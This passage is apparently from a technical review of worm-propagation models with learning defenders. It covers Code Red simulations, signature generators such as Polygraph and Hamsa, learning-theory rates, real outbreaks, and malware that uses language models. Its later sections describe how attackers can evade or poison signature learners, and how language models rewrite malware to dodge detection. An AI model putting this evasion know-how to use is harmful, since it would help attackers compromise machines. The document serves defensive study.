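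The 95th percentile matters because a lag makes the size of the outbreak depend on early chance again. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines on average, but 80 per cent at the 95th percentile. When an outbreak starts from one machine, the number infected by the end of a long lag is more than three times the average in about one case in 20. A defender who plans for the average will therefore fairly often have too small a margin.

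### Filters on only some of the paths

Moore and colleagues then stopped assuming that protection was universal. They reconstructed the internet's routes as of 19 July 2001 from a table of 11,582 autonomous systems. These are the separately run networks, such as those of internet providers and large companies, that make up the internet. They placed 338,652 of Code Red's actual victims in these networks and assumed that traffic between any two networks followed the shortest route. Filters could then stop only packets that passed through a participating network.

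They tried two ways of placing the filters, each with a two-hour reaction time. In one, a random share of the autonomous systems protected their customers' networks at the border. When 75 per cent of them took part, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours. In the other, the best-connected internet providers filtered everything that crossed their networks. Filtering by the 20 largest limited the worm to a minority of the machines, and filtering by the 40 largest kept it below 5 per cent.

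The providers do better because they also carry traffic between other networks. The ten largest are on 88 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines, compared with 75 per cent for the three-quarters of autonomous systems that filtered only their own customers' traffic. Getting 40 companies to cooperate is much easier than getting thousands to, but 40 competitors in different countries would still have to agree on what to block and block it within hours.

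Even the better arrangement, with filters at the 100 largest providers, did not contain a fast worm. A worm that sent 100 probes a second infected at least 18 per cent of the vulnerable machines, even when the filters reacted in less than a second. It spread along the routes between vulnerable machines that had no filter, which were about 1 per cent of the total.

In the learning model, such gaps keep the miss probability above a fixed minimum, so the defender's learning stagnates whatever the value of the exponent a. Even with a perfect signature and filters at the 100 largest providers, the standard Code Red would grow by about 0.9 per cent an hour, doubling roughly every three days. Defenders could stop this growth by removing infected machines within four and a half days on average.

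This calculation is probably too optimistic, because it spreads the gaps in filtering evenly over all the machines. For the worm with 100 probes a second, it predicts about 1,800 infections in a day, or half a per cent of the vulnerable machines, while the simulation gave at least 18 per cent. The calculation uses an average instead of the 95th percentile, but that accounts for only a factor of about three. The more likely reason for the difference is that the unfiltered routes cluster. Two machines inside the same network can usually reach each other without crossing a provider's filter, so one infected machine in a large network can expose all the others there. A single miss probability for the whole internet leaves out this clustering, so a defender deciding where to put filters needs a model that includes how the networks are connected.

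### Which model suits which question

An epidemic model without learning is better for working out how much time the defender has. It predicts when an unfiltered worm will reach a given size, which sets the deadline for the first signature. It also suits questions about patching. Valizadeh and van Dijk cite a simulation by Provos in which patching could save half of the vulnerable machines only if it began before 5 per cent of them were infected. The standard Code Red curve reaches 5 per cent after about 12 hours. According to *Internet Quarantine*, most of the machines vulnerable to the real worm stayed vulnerable for 16 days.

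Modern epidemic models still serve these purposes. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) adds groups for exposed and vaccinated machines and calculates the outbreak threshold, the largest number of machines infected at one time, and the time to that peak. These calculations don't require a signature generator, and including f(l) would only add another function to measure.

The learning model is better for deciding how good the defence must be. It shows that a classifier that catches twice as many packets is as useful as a signature generator that needs half as many samples. A defender can't compare the two using an epidemic model with a fixed removal rate. However, the learning model needs a lag before a defender can use it to set the deadline, and a removal term for any outbreak that lasts more than a day or so.

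Like the time-zone model, *Understanding Malware Propagation Dynamics through Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) uses a rate that changes without any learning by the defender. The worm's growth rate declines exponentially on a fixed schedule, regardless of how many packets the defender has captured.

The newer model in *E-UDE* (Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) comes closer. It combines epidemic equations with a small neural network, both fitted to records of Code Red's scans. A variable for the defenders' response rises with the number of infected machines and speeds up their removal. The response also fades, and with the fitted values it halves every five and a half hours if nothing renews it. This reasonably describes staff going home after an emergency, but a signature doesn't fade this way, and a filter that has learned to recognise a worm can still block it next month.

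Kumar and colleagues tested a simple equation on later parts of the record. It matched the shape of the curve, with correlations above 0.98, but got the height badly wrong. Their own model cut the typical error by about three-quarters or more. This is weak evidence about how the worm spread or what stopped it, though, because the model takes the smoothed scan record itself as an input, which they call external attacks. With the fitted values, there is almost no spread from machine to machine, since each infected machine infects only about 0.002 others before someone cleans it. A defender could not use such a model during a new outbreak without already having the record of how it went.

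A model of how to divide a limited budget needs players who make choices. Hossain, Calboreanu and Wilson (2026), in *GTI-mSEMP Framework*, object to fixed infection and recovery rates for much the same reason as Valizadeh and van Dijk, but make the rates depend on spending instead of samples. An attacker and a defender each divide their resources among three layers of a sensor network, from the gateways down to the individual sensors, and these choices change the rates. In their simulations, a defender who kept adjusting the division did better than one who followed a fixed plan or protected only the gateways, provided that the defender's spending was at least as effective as the attacker's. But if neither side changes its spending, the defence does not improve over time, no matter how many attacks the defender has seen.

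## How fast real defenders learn

Valizadeh and van Dijk worked out what would happen if a defender learned at a given rate, but they did not fit their learning curves to data from real defenders. The most direct evidence on real rates comes from tests of programs that write worm signatures automatically, conducted between 2004 and 2006. The programs learned very quickly, some from only three samples, but most of the worms were artificial and someone else had already collected the samples.

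### From payloads to a signature

In 2005 Newsome, Karp and Song described *Polygraph*, a system that generates signatures for detecting polymorphic worms. They examined more than 15 software flaws and found that nearly all forced an exploit to contain some fixed bytes. For instance, an attack on the Apache web server had to include the word GET, the protocol name HTTP/1.1, two "Host" headers and part of a return address. The attacker could vary almost everything else.

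Polygraph starts from a copy of the network traffic. It joins the packets of each connection into one string of bytes, called a flow, and sorts the flows by protocol and port. A separate classifier then puts each flow into a suspicious pool or an innocuous pool. The classifier can rely on crude signs, such as whether the sender has been scanning for open ports, because the generator tolerates some mistakes.

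The program next searches the suspicious pool for tokens, which are strings of at least two bytes that appear in at least three flows. It ignores a string that occurs only inside a longer one, so it keeps "HTTP" and drops "TTP".

Polygraph can combine the tokens in several ways. A conjunction signature matches any flow that contains all of them. A token-subsequence signature also requires them to appear in a fixed order, which Polygraph finds by lining up the flows and looking for long unbroken matches. These are less likely to be coincidences than scattered ones. Four given letters appear in order, with gaps allowed, in more than half of all random 1,000-byte strings, while a given three-letter word appears in about one in 17,000. A Bayes signature scores each token by how much more common it is in suspicious flows than in innocuous ones, and matches any flow whose total score passes a threshold.

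A real pool may contain several worms as well as harmless flows, so its flows may have no useful token in common. Polygraph therefore begins with each flow in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose joint signature would match the fewest innocuous flows. It stops when any further merger would cause too many false positives, and writes a signature for each cluster of at least three flows.

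Newsome and colleagues tested the Apache signatures on 125,301 ordinary web flows. The longest string common to all copies of the worm was the protocol name, which matched 92.5 per cent of the flows. The two bytes of the return address matched about ten flows, the conjunction signature matched three, and the token-subsequence signature matched one.

### How many samples the generators needed

Polygraph's signatures missed every later copy of the worm when they were generated from two samples, but none when they were generated from three or more. In the model, this is a learning delay of three samples, after which f jumps to 1. The conjunction and subsequence signatures still missed nothing when the pool contained five worm flows and 50 harmless ones. The Bayes signature missed everything once harmless flows made up more than 80 per cent of the pool, because it used only tokens found in at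 least a fifth of the flows.

The jump is so steep partly because Newsome and colleagues put a random value in every byte of their worms that could vary, to imitate a perfect disguise. Random bytes rarely match by chance, so anything three samples share is almost certainly essential to the exploit. A less thorough disguise that reuses the same filler can be harder to learn from.

In *Hamsa*, Li, Sanghi and colleagues tested a faster signature generator, also called Hamsa, on polymorphic worms. They knew of no polymorphic worm on the internet, so they made their own, two of them with the publicly available disguising programs CLET and TAPiON. In the tests of how many samples Hamsa needed, 20 per cent of the flows in each pool were harmless.

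| Generator and worm | Flows in the pool | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, Apache worm | 2 worm flows | 100% | not reported |
| Polygraph, Apache worm | 3 or more worm flows | 0% | 0.0008–0.008% |
| Hamsa, three worms with random filler | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Hamsa, CLET and TAPiON | 10–50 | 5% in one example | not reported |
| Hamsa, CLET and TAPiON | 100 | 0% | 0.06% and 0.18% |

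These results contradict Valizadeh and van Dijk, who quote a false-negative rate of 5 per cent for Hamsa after 100 to 500 samples. Li and colleagues report the 5 per cent for a signature built from a pool of 10 to 50 flows, and recommend using 100 flows to avoid it. The 500 appears in their speed tests, where Hamsa processed a pool of that size in about six seconds. Hamsa's error kept falling in these tests, so a filter stuck at 5 per cent, which lets Code Red spread at a twentieth of its normal speed, does not represent it fairly.

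The size of the drop in error is less certain. Li and colleagues tested each signature on 5,000 more copies of the worm, and every signature caught them all. But a signature that missed one copy in 1,700 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing that test. Even at that miss rate, Code Red would take about two months to double, so the misses would be harmless over the life of an outbreak.

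Neither experiment gives an exponent, because the published error goes from total failure to zero, or from 5 per cent to zero, with no measurements in between. The worms were also not designed to mislead the generator. When Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues (2008) planted misleading samples in the pool in *LISABETH*, Hamsa's signature missed every new copy of the worm.

### Collecting the samples

If three to 100 samples are enough, the time it takes to collect them may matter more than the learning curve. Simulations of Autograph, a signature generator from 2004, show how long collection can take. Autograph cuts each suspicious flow into blocks and uses the most common blocks as signatures. This works for a worm that leaves one long stretch of bytes unchanged, but Newsome and colleagues argue that no single string can identify a well-disguised worm without also matching harmless traffic.

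On a day of real web traffic, Autograph found every worm flow and flagged no harmless ones, as long as the operator set it to cover 90 to 94.8 per cent of the pool of suspicious flows. Above that range, it began to generate signatures for harmless flows that the classifier had put in the pool by mistake. The test was easy because it used the same day's traffic to create and check the signatures.

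The simulations followed a worm like Code Red that started on 25 machines, with each infected machine probing ten addresses a second. A typical monitor at a single site took more than two and a half hours to collect five payloads. By then the worm had infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. With 63 monitors, placed in 1 per cent of the networks that had vulnerable machines, the first monitor to collect five payloads did so after about 65 minutes, when the worm had infected less than 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines. When the monitors shared the addresses that had been scanning them, the time fell to about 25 minutes.

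The simulations use the same generator throughout and vary only the sampling probability σ. A defender who watches one office network has such a small σ that even a generator that needs only five samples produces a signature too late. Computing time can add to the delay. Polygraph took up to ten minutes to cluster 25 samples and write the signatures. That matters little against Code Red, but Slammer infected nearly all its victims in ten minutes.

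### What learning theory predicts

Li and colleagues' 5 per cent error shows why a generator can learn so fast. One of the disguising programs had used the letters "ER" as filler in 95 per cent of the worm's copies. If every sample in the pool contained "ER", Hamsa would treat the letters as essential and miss the other 5 per cent of copies. The chance that n independent samples all contain "ER" is 0.95^n, which is 66 per cent for eight samples, 13 per cent for 40 and less than 2 per cent for 80. On average, this token therefore adds 0.05 × 0.95^n to the miss probability, an amount that falls exponentially as n grows.

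Bousquet and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any learner that chooses from a finite list of rules. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the error falls exponentially as n grows, whatever the source of the examples.

The classical worst-case rate of 1/n comes from letting the source change as n grows. After n samples, the most harmful filler token is one that appears in about n of every n + 1 copies, which adds about 1/(2.7n) to the average miss probability. A rarer token would already have dropped out of the signature, and a more common one would cause fewer misses. For a worm whose code stays the same, the average miss probability therefore falls exponentially, at a rate specific to that worm. The highest miss probability across all worms at each n falls like 1/n, which is the borderline rate for containment.

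The sum of misses is easy to bound for signatures of this kind if updates are instantaneous, the samples contain no harmless flows, and the generator keeps exactly the tokens common to all the samples so far. A copy of the worm gets past the filter only if it lacks one of those tokens. If the defender captures that copy, the generator permanently drops the missing token. Each filler token can therefore cause at most one miss among the captured copies, however common it is. With 100 filler tokens and a delay of three samples, the sum of misses cannot exceed 103. At Code Red's ratio of 0.08 successes per sample, for σ = 0.001, 103 misses would mean about eight infected machines beyond the first. This argument follows from the models and is not a published result.

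Other kinds of signature may learn more slowly. Some generators look for an unusually long field in a request, because attacks that overflow a program's memory often need one. Such a generator has to learn a cut-off length. Bousquet and colleagues show that for a cut-off on a continuous scale, no learner can guarantee an error that falls faster than 1/n for every source. The closest examples on either side of the cut-off typically leave a gap of about 1/n between them, and the learner has to guess where in that gap the boundary lies. (Lengths are whole numbers of bytes, so with enough samples the fall becomes exponential after all.)

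"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that, apart from trivial cases, when some rule in a set fits the source perfectly, the best guaranteed error falls exponentially with the number of examples n, falls like 1/n, or may fall arbitrarily slowly. The last type includes a learner with no restriction on its rules, which will eventually learn any pattern, but with no limit known in advance on how long that takes. Where the worst-case theory gives a guarantee, the error is roughly d/n, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. The effect of d is much the same as that of the slowing constant A. A generator with more flexible rules can describe more worms, but it may need proportionally more samples.

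How fast a defender learns depends on the learning algorithm as well as the set of rules. Many programs pick a rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the samples. According to *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024), the error rate of this method sometimes falls only as fast as log(n)/n, where n is the number of samples. Over 10,000 samples, that rate adds up to about 42 misses, compared with just under ten for 1/n.

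All these rates assume that a perfect rule exists. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, dropped that assumption. The error then approaches the lowest level any available rule can reach, and the rates describe only the excess above that level. For infinite sets of rules, the excess falls almost exponentially, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found a similar set of rates for the method that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the samples.

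The papers do not discuss worms. The last column below is an inference that applies the sum of misses to the papers' rates and treats their error as missed attacks.

| How the error falls with n samples | Example | Attacker's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | Finite list of possible signatures | Stays bounded |
| 1/n | Cut-off on a continuous scale | Grows like log n |
| log(n)/n | Some learners that minimise mistakes on the samples | Grows like (log n)² |
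| Slightly faster than 1/√n | Noisy labels, many infinite sets of rules | May grow almost like √n |
| To a level above zero | No available rule separates attacks from harmless traffic | Grows in proportion to n |

Treating the error this way leaves out a choice the defender has, because the theory also counts false positives. If some attack packets look exactly like legitimate ones, the defender can let both through or drop both. The miss probability is stuck above some minimum only if the defender refuses to drop the legitimate packets. In practice nearly every defender refuses, so learning stagnates for that kind of attack.

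Mislabelled samples need not have the same effect. Hamsa's pools contained 20 per cent harmless flows, and its finished signatures still missed no attacks. If labels are wrong at random and less than half of the time, and the correct signature is among those available, the error floor in the theory comes from the wrong labels, not from missed attacks. The defender does learn more slowly, however. A guarantee only slightly better than 1/√n is close to the rate of the slow defender with a = 0.5.

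### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly test detectors that classify programs instead of network packets. Unlike Polygraph, these detectors have already learned from many older kinds of malware when a new one appears. The models assume that a defender with no samples blocks nothing, but these detectors can block a substantial share of the new malware before they have any samples of it.

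*VOLTRON* (2025) reports that its detector caught 95.2 per cent of malware from families (groups of variants of the same malicious program) absent from its training data. If the learning defender with a = 2 began an outbreak at that level and then followed the rest of its curve, Code Red's ceiling would drop from 82 machines to about 19. But the detector also flagged 2.72 per cent of harmless programs, over a thousand times the false-positive rate of Polygraph's conjunction signature. That rate is too high for an internet provider to block traffic based on the detector's results. In a harder test, the false-positive rate reached 20 per cent and accuracy fell from 96 to 82 per cent. The paper recommends regular retraining.

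A larger test in *EMBER2024* (2025) gives a similar impression. It mixed 2,709 malicious files from 75 new families with 303,000 harmless ones. The detector scored 0.90 on a measure where a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.01. Because the measure averages over all possible alarm thresholds, it can't be used to work out how many malicious files a company would miss at its chosen threshold.

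According to *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026), variants of a new malware family are harder to detect because the detector has few samples to learn from. Artificial examples can help, but earlier methods of generating them generally assumed tens or hundreds of real samples, and nobody had shown that they worked with only a handful. Rullo's method is meant for such cases, and it improved the detection of unseen variants in tests on real malware. It creates examples by shifting the detector's internal representation of harmless programs in the direction that distinguishes malware, so nobody has to build and run real variants. In the model, this would lower A, but it could not make up for a family that later changes in an unexpected direction.

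*Towards Online Malware Detection using Process Resource Utilization Metrics* (2026) comes closest of these studies to giving a learning curve, because it varies the number of samples. Its detector measures how much of a computer's resources each running program uses, and keeps learning as new programs arrive. Its accuracy was about 65 per cent with labels for about half of the malware, and 75 per cent with labels for about 90 per cent.

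These two points are not enough to estimate the exponent a, because the estimate depends on where the error would level off. The error falls from 35 to 25 per cent as the number of labelled samples grows 1.8-fold. This gives a = 0.57 if the error would eventually reach zero, a = 1 if it would level off at 12.5 per cent, and almost 1.9 if it would level off at 20 per cent. Accuracy also mixes misses with false alarms. The study supports only the weaker conclusion that more labelled attacks helped and that the detector was still far from good enough to contain anything.

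Detectors also get worse if nobody retrains them. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data and tested them on files collected five years later, in successive four-month periods. Most of the deep neural networks, which learn directly from a program's bytes, did well only at first. Detectors that used features chosen by experts held up better. The models of the defender's learning assume that f never falls, which is reasonable for one unchanged worm over a few weeks but would be a poor assumption over several years. Over that time, the defender needs some share of the new samples just to stay at the same level.

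### How long organisations take

A good detector helps only after somebody has noticed the attack and distributed the update. Newsome and colleagues wrote in 2005 that experts typically produced a signature hours or days after a worm's release, so they automated the work.

Organisations still often take days to notice an intruder. In the cases the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, intruders had been inside the network for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. Patching is slower. According to Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

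These figures don't estimate the lag D for a worm. Most of Mandiant's intruders were people trying to stay unnoticed, who make few moves and leave few samples, while a scanning worm soon becomes obvious to anyone watching unused addresses. Still, the figures suggest that the average victim is unlikely to be able to respond within the few hours that even Code Red allows. Containing a fast worm probably requires an organisation that sees many victims at once and can change something for all of them.

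### What stopped real worms

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread to more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code on the first day of the outbreak and registered it. New copies then shut down on any machine that could reach the address.

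This was fast learning from a single sample, but no smooth curve describes it. Every copy of the worm already contained the off switch, so Hutchins did not need to recognise its packets or send anybody a signature. The defence therefore had almost no lag, but it worked only because the worm's developers had included the check, which they could have left out.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was never contained in the models' sense. It too exploited a Windows flaw that already had a patch. Infected machines looked for instructions at hundreds of new web addresses a day, which the worm calculated from the date. A group of companies and researchers worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them. This largely kept the botnet's owners from controlling it but didn't clean the machines, and about a million were still infected six years later. The attacker won if success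 is measured by the number of infected machines, but could make little use of them.

The closest case to the learning defender is Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread in September 2025 through npm, the public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. When developers installed an infected package, the worm stole their passwords and access keys and used them to publish infected versions of their own packages. GitHub, the company that runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the worm. Every new copy had to pass through the registry, so one filter covered all the paths, as Valizadeh and van Dijk assume. But a modified version appeared that November and infected hundreds more packages.

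Patching, which the 2019 models leave out, was important in the first two cases because up-to-date machines were never vulnerable. In all three cases, analysts took apart one or a few copies and looked for something that all the others would depend on. The defenders did not win by collecting thousands of samples and gradually improving a signature. If that is typical, a short delay followed by a jump describes f(l) better than the power laws do, and the length of the delay depends on people.

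### How to measure f(l)

To estimate a real learning curve, researchers would need the attack packets from a real outbreak in the order they arrived. They could train the generator on the first 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, and test each signature on later packets. They would have to hold the false-positive rate constant, since a generator can always miss fewer attacks by blocking more traffic.

*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) offers a template for the next step. It trains each model on seven different amounts of data and fits a curve with three unknowns. In the notation used here, the curve is

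1 − f(l) = c + B/l^a,

where c is the floor, B sets the scale and a is the learning exponent. The study repeats the training and the fit several times for the same dataset and model to see how much the exponent varies. For a worm, researchers could also compare packets captured in different networks. A learning delay would need a fourth unknown, because no curve of this form stays flat and then drops.

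The test sets would have to be large. If a signature missed 10 per cent of packets after 100 samples and there were no floor, then after 10,000 samples it would miss about 16 packets in 10,000 if a is 0.9, and about six if a is 1.1. Those exponents are on opposite sides of the threshold for containment, but they could hardly be distinguished with a test set of 1,000 packets. A small floor would make them even harder to distinguish.

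The same records should include the number of attack packets that passed the sensors uncaptured, which gives σ. They should also include the times at which the defender captured the first sample, finished each signature and installed it on the filters, which give D. An internet provider sees only some of a worm's packets and seldom keeps their contents. A package registry like npm could keep more complete records, because it receives every infected upload with a time stamp, including those its filter failed to recognise.

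## Attackers who change exploits or corrupt the samples

A learning curve measured from one outbreak describes only one exploit. An attacker with a second exploit can start over against a defender who has no samples of it. The 2019 papers model this as several games played at once, each with its own sample count and detection probability. The attacker's total is the sum of successes across the games.

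### Adding up several exploits

In the Markov paper, Valizadeh and van Dijk prove a composition theorem for this case. Suppose the attacker has m exploits and the defender accepts a total risk of 2^(−s). The defender allots a risk of 2^(−s)/m to each game and finds the number k_i that the attacker reaches in game i with at most that probability. The attacker then reaches the sum k_1 + … + k_m with probability at most 2^(−s).

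The proof is short. An attacker whose total reaches the sum must have reached k_i in at least one game, and the risks of the m games add up to no more than 2^(−s). (The paper tightens each game's s by ln m, but with powers of two it has to be log2 m.)

For the inverse-square defender in the earlier example, the guarantee for one exploit and 10,000 moves was 34 machines at a risk of one half. With ten exploits, each game has to meet a risk of one in 20, which raises its guarantee to 37 machines and makes the total 370. Dividing the risk raises each guarantee only slightly, so the total grows almost in proportion to the number of exploits. But the total depends mostly on the exploit that the defender learns most slowly.

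In the propagation paper's main example, where a = 2, A = 1,000 and σ = 0.001, Code Red stalls at about 80 machines. If the attacker then releases a fresh exploit that works on another 350,000 machines, the sample count for it starts at zero and the attacker gains about 80 more. Starting from 80 machines instead of one makes the second worm spread faster, as a higher scan rate would, but doesn't increase the number of machines it gains. A botnet of 10,000 machines would take about 125 exploits of this quality.

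A stockpile of exploits is more dangerous when the defender is slow to distribute signatures, because each exploit then compromises more machines than the one before it. With a lag of one hour, the first exploit compromises about 120 machines, and all 120 scan unhindered during the first hour of the second attack. Solving the same equations numerically gives about 290 additional machines for the second exploit.

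If signatures take effect at once, the attacker's decision depends on the price of an exploit and the value of the machines it captures. At 80 machines per exploit, a $10,000 exploit pays for itself only if each machine is worth at least $125. A spammer would probably stop buying exploits at that price, but a gang that extorts money from companies might continue.

Artificial intelligence may be making new exploits cheaper to develop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first zero-day exploit that the group believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it and warned the software's developers, which may have prevented its use. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login but still needed a valid password, so its success probability p would have been far below that of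 a worm's exploit. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November, Google and its subsidiary Mandiant had found a framework that exploited flaws without human input. Those flaws already had patches, but organisations often take weeks to install them.

A laboratory worm combines several exploits in one program. Harper (2026), in *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers*, reports that it uses an openly available AI model running on a single graphics processor. According to Lrytas' *Savarankiškai „mąstantis“ virusas* (2026), University of Toronto researchers and their partners designed it to choose a way into each new machine instead of relying on one preset flaw. Such a worm produces fewer samples of each exploit. After 10,000 samples, the a = 2 defender has lost about 410 machines if the samples come equally from ten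 exploits, compared with 74 if they all come from one.

The defender can reduce the number of games by learning the flaw instead of the exploit. *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Newsome, Karp and Song mainly about misleading samples, gives the example of a request field that overflows a program's memory only if it exceeds a certain length. A filter that blocks longer fields stops every exploit of that flaw, including those nobody has written yet. Ten exploits for one flaw then count as a single game, and the attacker gets about 80 machines from them instead of 800.

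To find such a rule, the defender has to run the vulnerable program, watch an attack take it over and work out which features of the request mattered. That is harder to set up than a generator that only compares packets. This method also doesn't help when the attacker doesn't need a flaw. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June 2026 intrusion in which the attacker logged in with stolen credentials.

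### Payloads that vary

An attacker with only one exploit can still vary the rest of the packet. In the propagation paper, Valizadeh and van Dijk give a worm whose copies are all alike a small slowing constant A and a large exponent a, and a polymorphic worm a large A and a small a. A is larger for the polymorphic worm because its samples have less in common, so the defender needs more of them to separate the essential bytes from the filler. The exponent is smaller if unusual variants keep turning up after the defender has learned the common ones. Increasing A from 1,000 to 10,000 and reducing a from 2 to 1.5 raises Code Red's ceiling from 82 machines to about 1,630. If the disguise also halves the sampling probability, that higher ceiling doubles.

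These parameter changes are assumptions, and they don't fit every disguise. For example, Polygraph needed only three samples of a worm that varied all its inessential bytes at random. The effect of a disguise depends on how much of the packet has to stay the same.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can disguise a program by rewriting all of it, whereas older methods mostly re-encoded it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) separates malware seen in real operations from experiments, and most of the real cases don't involve malware that rewrites itself.

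| Malware | What the language model does | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands for the malware while it runs | Used by the Russian state group APT28 against Ukraine |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote harmless-looking filler code for the malware | Used against Ukrainian organisations |
| Script in the June 2026 intrusion | Wrote a one-off program to map the victim's network | Used in a real intrusion |
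| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code, every hour in one version | In development or testing |

PROMPTFLUX prompts Gemini, Google's language model, for new versions of its source code. In the samples that Google studied, the developers had disabled the function that would install a new version, and the malware could not yet break into a network. The design also limits how well rewriting can disguise the malware. One version's instructions required Gemini to keep the original decoy program, the Gemini access key and the instructions for the next rewrite. A defender can look for these fixed elements, although a rewrite may disguise them. Google also disabled the accounts involved. A later program, CLOSEDQUORUM, may be harder to cut off. It uses four AI models and can keep operating if it loses one, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots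 to run itself*. However, it uses the models to choose its next action rather than to rewrite its code.

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, measured how much variation a language model can produce. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write many working versions of a program that finds, encrypts and sends out files. When they told the model to avoid its earlier solutions, for three of the program's four parts a standard method for grouping similar programs left at least 88 per cent of the versions ungrouped. Each working version cost between $0.41 and $0.73. Yet one signature detected all of them, because the model never changed the places where the four parts connect.

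In the model's terms, the attacker produced a great deal of variety but gained very little in A or a. This conclusion applies only to programs built from the same set of parts. The researchers also found the signature by examining the whole collection, so the experiment doesn't show how many samples a defender would need. They also tried seven small models that could run on an ordinary computer. Only the largest produced working code at a noticeable rate, about 5 per cent of its attempts.

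Other experiments have been less reassuring. In *LLMalMorph* (2025), a language model produced 618 variants of ten malware samples, and detection rates fell for more than 72 per cent of them. These lower rates indicate the defender's starting point but do not measure how quickly the defender would catch up.

The script in the June intrusion shows that the answer depends on what the defender records. SC Media notes that signature matching is ineffective against a program that exists in only one copy. A text signature learned from that script is probably useless against the next one, which would in effect reset l to zero. But the attacker used the script to list users, computers and groups in a familiar way, so a defender who records behaviour can use what they learn from one intrusion to detect another.

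### Samples that mislead

Besides hiding information from the defender through polymorphism, an attacker can supply wrong information. In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues, who also designed Polygraph, describe a "delusive" attacker, whose samples are all genuine, correctly labelled worm packets but contain features meant to mislead the learner. If the early copies of a worm share features that the exploit doesn't need, Polygraph's signature will require them, and later copies without them will get through.

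They modelled a worm that could infect one million machines and a defender who monitors 1,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, recognises every scan that reaches them, and updates all filters instantly. The defender needs five samples and loses 4,990 machines against an ordinary polymorphic worm, but loses 330,000 against a worm that has 400 misleading features and abandons them one at a time.

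In the learning-defender model, this is a delay L* of 400 samples instead of five. Each time the worm abandons another feature, a signature that matched every earlier copy matches none of the new ones, so f falls back to zero. In a second version of the attack, each copy contains a random selection of the 400 features, and the curve stalls. By the paper's formula, the miss probability starts at about a third and is still 21 per cent after 500 samples and 14 per cent after 1,000. The worm infects 305,000 machines.

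Much of the damage occurs because the defender in this simulation captures only about one scan in 4.3 million, so it loses roughly 1,000 machines per sample at first. If it captured one scan in 1,000, as in the propagation paper's example, it would lose about 93 machines during a delay of 400 samples. Instant updates matter at least as much. If each new signature took one minute to reach the filters, 400 updates would take almost seven hours. At the growth rates researchers measured in 2001, Code Red could infect between 38,000 and 111,000 machines in that time.

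Hamsa, the faster generator from 2006, resists the random version better than Polygraph. With one choice of settings, it missed 5 per cent of the worm's copies after 100 samples, while Polygraph missed 70 per cent. Polygraph's Bayes signature, which scores features instead of requiring all of them, withstands both versions but fails against another attack. If the worm borrows features from a small share of legitimate traffic, the defender may have to choose between blocking that traffic and missing every copy of the worm, however many samples it collects.

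### How many mistakes an attacker can force

These attacks exploit weaknesses in particular programs, but Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that no program that extracts patterns from samples can avoid such attacks entirely.

In this model, the correct signature consists of n critical tokens, all of which must be present. For each critical token, the attacker can create a "reflecting set" of r tokens, including the real one, that look equally likely to the learner. This gives r^n possible signatures. The learner classifies one packet at a time, finds out the correct answer and updates. The attacker knows what kind of algorithm the learner uses, but cannot falsify the answers or change the correct signature.

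Under these conditions, the attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n × log2 r mistakes, and any randomised learner to make at least half as many on average. The attacker can choose packets for which even the best guess only halves the remaining possibilities, so r^n possibilities lead to log2(r^n) = n × log2 r mistakes. This bound is nearly the best possible, because an algorithm called Winnow, which adjusts a weight for each token after every mistake, makes about n(log2 r + log2 n) mistakes. *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, by Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer, shows for a closely related problem that the mistakes of the older Perceptron algorithm can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, while Winnow's grow only with the logarithm of that number.

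These bounds count both missed attacks and blocked legitimate packets. A learner that may make only one kind of mistake does much worse:

| What the learner may do | Mistakes the attacker can force | With n = 5 and r = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Make both kinds of mistake | n log2 r | 32 |
| Never block a legitimate packet | n(r − 1) missed attacks | 400 |
| Never miss an attack | r^n − 1 blocked legitimate packets | 3.5 billion |

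The example uses 400 misleading tokens, as in *Paragraph*, and the second row matches the 400 samples for which Polygraph's signature failed. Polygraph did so badly because its signature matches only traffic with every feature its samples share, which also means it almost never blocks legitimate traffic. A defender willing to block some legitimate packets while learning could make far fewer mistakes, but few network operators would accept this.

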